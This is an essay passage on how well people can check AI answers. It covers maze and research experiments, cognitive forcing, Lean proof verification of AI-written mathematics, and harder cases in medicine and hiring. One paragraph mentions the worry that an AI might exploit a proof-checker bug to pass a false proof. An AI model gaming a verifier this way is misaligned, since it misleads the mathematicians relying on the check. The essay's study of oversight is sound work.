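Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a scripted AI suggested which to choose. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted in the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

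On mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, participants accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighted route as without it. On 50 by 50 mazes, which were a lot of work to solve alone, participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate.

The form of the explanation also affected how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Another group got the route as written directions (such as "left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. On the medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route. Across all the mazes, they accepted no fewer than people who saw no route. In a further test on hard mazes, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, though it had only 15 people.

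People also checked more when they had more to gain. In another experiment, 114 participants solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. If careful checking raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 100%, it earns an extra 10 cents per maze with the 50-cent bonus but only 0.2 cents with the 1-cent bonus.

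People have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, even perfect checking adds only 5 percentage points, compared with 20 if it is right 80% of the time. Checking would have to take a quarter of the effort to be equally worthwhile. A reviewer who accepts everything from the more accurate AI may be using their time sensibly, even if their employer pays them to catch its mistakes.

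*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A description of how the AI reasoned is not enough to verify its answer. Suppose an AI predicts that a student will fail a course, citing little study, many absences and poor earlier grades. A teacher can confirm all three facts and still not know whether the student will fail, because some students like this one pass. In the maze, by contrast, a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right.

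Fok's claim is slightly too strong, because a reason can help a reviewer without settling whether the AI is right. In the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues, for example, the citations gave doctors some information about which answers to doubt, but not enough to justify overruling the AI whenever they found no support for its answer.

The maze experiments were also unusually favourable to explanations. Every wrong answer came with a visibly faulty route, whereas a language model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Catching the AI's mistake also reveals the right answer only when the question is yes-or-no. A participant who rejects one maze exit still has three to choose from, and a doctor who rejects a diagnosis may have dozens.

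### Knowledge the AI lacks

Someone who already knows the right answer can easily check one they are given. This probably explains much of the success in the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where many people seem to have answered for themselves when they could and otherwise deferred to the language model.

In 399 conversations about factual questions that Recchia and colleagues re-analysed, people who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. The gap was wider in a repetition of the experiment, at 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests that people did not succeed mainly by cross-examining the model, because longer conversations should then have gone better. The pattern did not appear on a second set of questions, about the content of a text, where people sent about 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong,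 so the gain on those questions must have had some other source.

A short calculation shows why the strategy works less well as models improve. Suppose a person answers a share *k* of the questions alone and is right on a share *q* of those. The AI answers the rest, and its accuracy is *A* on both kinds of question. Together they score *kq* + (1 − *k*)*A*, which differs from the AI's own score by

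*k*(*q* − *A*).

This table shows the difference for someone who answers 30% of the questions alone.

| AI's accuracy | Person always right on their own questions | Person right on 90% of their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +9 points | +6 points |
| 90% | +3 | 0 |
| 95% | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Someone who is sometimes wrong about what they know still adds a good deal when paired with a weak AI. If they use the same strategy with a strong AI, the pair is less accurate than the AI alone. To avoid this, people would have to become more selective about when to trust themselves as the AI improves.

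People still have an advantage when they know something that no model could have learned from text, such as that a patient has stopped taking their tablets. Often the easiest way to use such a fact is to tell the AI. The person may then not need to make the final decision, if the AI gives the fact its proper weight. The AI may give it too little, since the small models that Ma, Zou and colleagues tested corrected fewer of their mistakes when the evidence looked like someone's opinion. A doctor who adds a fact should therefore check whether the AI uses it, and be ready to overrule an answer that ignores it.

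### Sources that don't depend on the AI

A reviewer who doesn't know the answer can look it up. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the UK to look up answers to 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban.

For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. These estimates were little better than guesses. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any other AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always; it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

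| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who researched after seeing GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People who also had GPT-4's suggested questions | 73% |
| People who researched without any AI | 73% |

After about 16 hours of research each, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. The research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the right answer, but GPT-4's answer was usually right. When it was wrong, the research made them more confident in the wrong answer too. They gained more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to improve on GPT-4.

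Recchia and colleagues suspect *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. One question asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. GPT-4 began by explaining which words mean "At the funeral, I", and someone who looked these up and found that GPT-4 was right might trust its answer more. But both translations began with those words. They differed only in the verb, *klaku* or *krixa*, so participants needed to look up those two words to choose between the translations.

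GPT-4's suggested questions included the two verbs, but also the opening words. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the problems GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so an AI that has made a mistake may not be the best guide to finding it. Among the first 67 participants, those with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without (72% and 74%, p = 0.027). For the remaining 39, the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus of $15 for almost every right answer, and the difference disappeared.

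The group that worked without AI had only ten members, so its average is imprecise. Two of them were right on 90% and 88% of the questions, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others were right on 50% and 58%. Online sources were evidently good enough for a skilled researcher to do much better than GPT-4, and the people who saw its answer first had the same sources.

Reviewers might be less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes if they do their own research before seeing its answer. Someone else could then settle any disagreements between the reviewer and the AI, as in the second-opinion method of Berger and colleagues.

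### Attention and a first judgement

Many people don't examine explanations closely. In a 2025 online study of a decision-support system, participants often spent little time on its explanations. People who skim an explanation are unlikely to notice a mistake in it, even one that would be easy to check.

To get participants to pay attention, Marusich and colleagues made them wait until the whole explanation had appeared, but the explanations still didn't make them more accurate. People can read an explanation without checking it. Even the AI judges studied by Elasky and colleagues seemed to benefit from a critic only when they also checked its points for themselves.

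Another approach is *cognitive forcing*, designing the system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. For example, it might require them to answer first, or make them wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this reduced overreliance. But people also followed the AI less often when it was right, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

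When the AI is more accurate than the human, following it less often in all disputes makes the pair less accurate. In the X-ray example, a doctor who followed the AI 10 percentage points less often in every dispute would lose 2.2 right answers and gain 1.2.

There is little evidence that answering before consulting the AI makes people more selective. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who could consult the AI from the start. Both of Recchia's studies asked for a first judgement on every question, and participants still did no better than the AI. Results from Bentegeac and colleagues weakly suggest that doctors may also put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming.

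A reviewer who has to reach a full decision before seeing the AI's answer does as much work as they would deciding alone, so the AI can't save them any time. Answering first therefore conflicts with the aim of making checking easier than deciding.

Recording doctors' answers before they see the AI's still lets a hospital count how often the AI corrects them and how often it misleads them, which it can't do if they always see the AI's answer first. Doing this on a random tenth of cases would provide the same kind of record with a tenth of the effort, and could show the hospital which kinds of case need a doctor's independent judgement.

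### Mathematics as the most favourable case

A mathematical proof leads from accepted assumptions to a theorem, and one bad step is enough to invalidate it. Computers can now check every step. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language in which they can write both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. This check doesn't depend on how an AI came up with the proof, so nobody has to ask whether the AI's stated reasons were the real ones.

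This helps with what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result they rely on. Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took so much work that few people did it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians who subscribe to a leading AI model can now use the model to verify their own papers.

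On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its models, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A human reader can miss a wrong sign in a long manuscript, but Lean's proof-checking kernel will not accept a proof that depends on one.

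#### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It can't check that this statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Xena, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates the problem with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

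This statement is false, although it looks right. The natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement because it is well formed, and a well-formed statement can be false.

People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally restricted the statement to values of *n* that are both at least 3 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it. Every step of that proof would be correct, but it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

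The code can also prove a real theorem weaker than the one in the paper. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with verified code could easily assume that it does.

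A person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, particularly when an AI wrote both the formal statement and the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that translates a researcher's problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate program checks. If the translation is wrong, that program can accept every step of a proof of the wrong theorem.

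The comparison takes more work for some theorems than for others. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem itself can be stated correctly in a few lines, using terms from Mathlib, a library whose definitions human experts have checked. A mathematician who knows Lean can read those few lines and let the computer check the rest. No explanation of a medical diagnosis reduces a reviewer's work nearly as much.

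The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Axiom's computer-checked version depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for exceptional groups that Mathlib doesn't yet include. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This makes sense because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false, and a false statement should have no proof. But this evidence is indirect, and it would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

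#### Whether the check itself is sound

The other checks need less judgement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, includes checking that the code runs without errors, that the run includes the part containing the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets authors skip a proof with the command "sorry" and add their own axioms, including false ones. Another command reveals both by listing everything a proof has assumed.

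Even a mechanical check can require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen the code run. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code ran on it.

The kernel could also contain a bug that lets a false proof through. In 2026, AI models turned out to be very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to.

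Lean's developers responded by adding four more proof checkers, called kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them, as Lean's creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Breitner created one of these, con-leche, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. It comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself. Its compiler could still have a bug, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Here too, the gain comes from different errors, this time among machines that check other machines. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche, among other tools, to check it.

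None of these tools can determine whether a paper gives proper credit or meets other academic standards. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, 2026) reports a dispute over whether some earlier OpenAI results met such standards. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

In mathematics, the human reviewer therefore has the small but important job of checking that the formal statement matches its intended meaning. According to the Lean manual, an accepted proof is meaningful only if it does. The person who asked the question is in the best position to judge this because they know what they meant, and that knowledge stays valuable as AI gets better at finding proofs.

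### Why medicine and hiring are harder

A doctor could write a medical argument in a formal language. A program could then check that "prescribe X" follows from the premises that the patient has disease Y, that X works against Y, and that nothing rules X out. Solvers that compute which arguments are acceptable already do something like this. But the program couldn't check the premises. Mathematicians agree on their axioms in advance, whereas "X works against Y" is a claim about the world. It may be true for most patients and false for this one, so a valid derivation from it can still lead to the wrong treatment.

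Some parts of a medical argument are easy to check. A computer can recalculate a dose, search the notes for an allergy and confirm that a guideline contains the passage the AI cited. An AI could separate these parts from the ones that depend on judgement, so that the doctor has more time for the judgements. But a doctor who sees several confirmed facts may become too confident in the conclusion, as seems to have happened to Recchia's participants. Those facts support a diagnosis only if they would be less likely under the alternative diagnoses.

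Hospitals find out about some of their mistakes, and they can use these cases to learn which of the AI's reasons tend to accompany right answers. This gives doctors a better idea of when to double-check a diagnosis, though it doesn't verify the next one.

Employers get much less of this information, because they never learn how rejected candidates would have performed. Herbert, the human resources manager in the example by Baum and colleagues, can confirm April's qualifications, but he can't confirm that another candidate would do the job better. Mathematicians can compare a formal statement with the theorem they meant, but there is no agreed definition of the best candidate, and Herbert and his colleagues may disagree about what they are looking for.

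Herbert could test for race or gender discrimination without relying on the system's reasons. He could resubmit April's application with only her race and gender changed. If the system consistently ranked the new version higher, he would have strong evidence of discrimination. If the ranking stayed the same, the system might still be discriminating by using her college or postcode as a stand-in for race.
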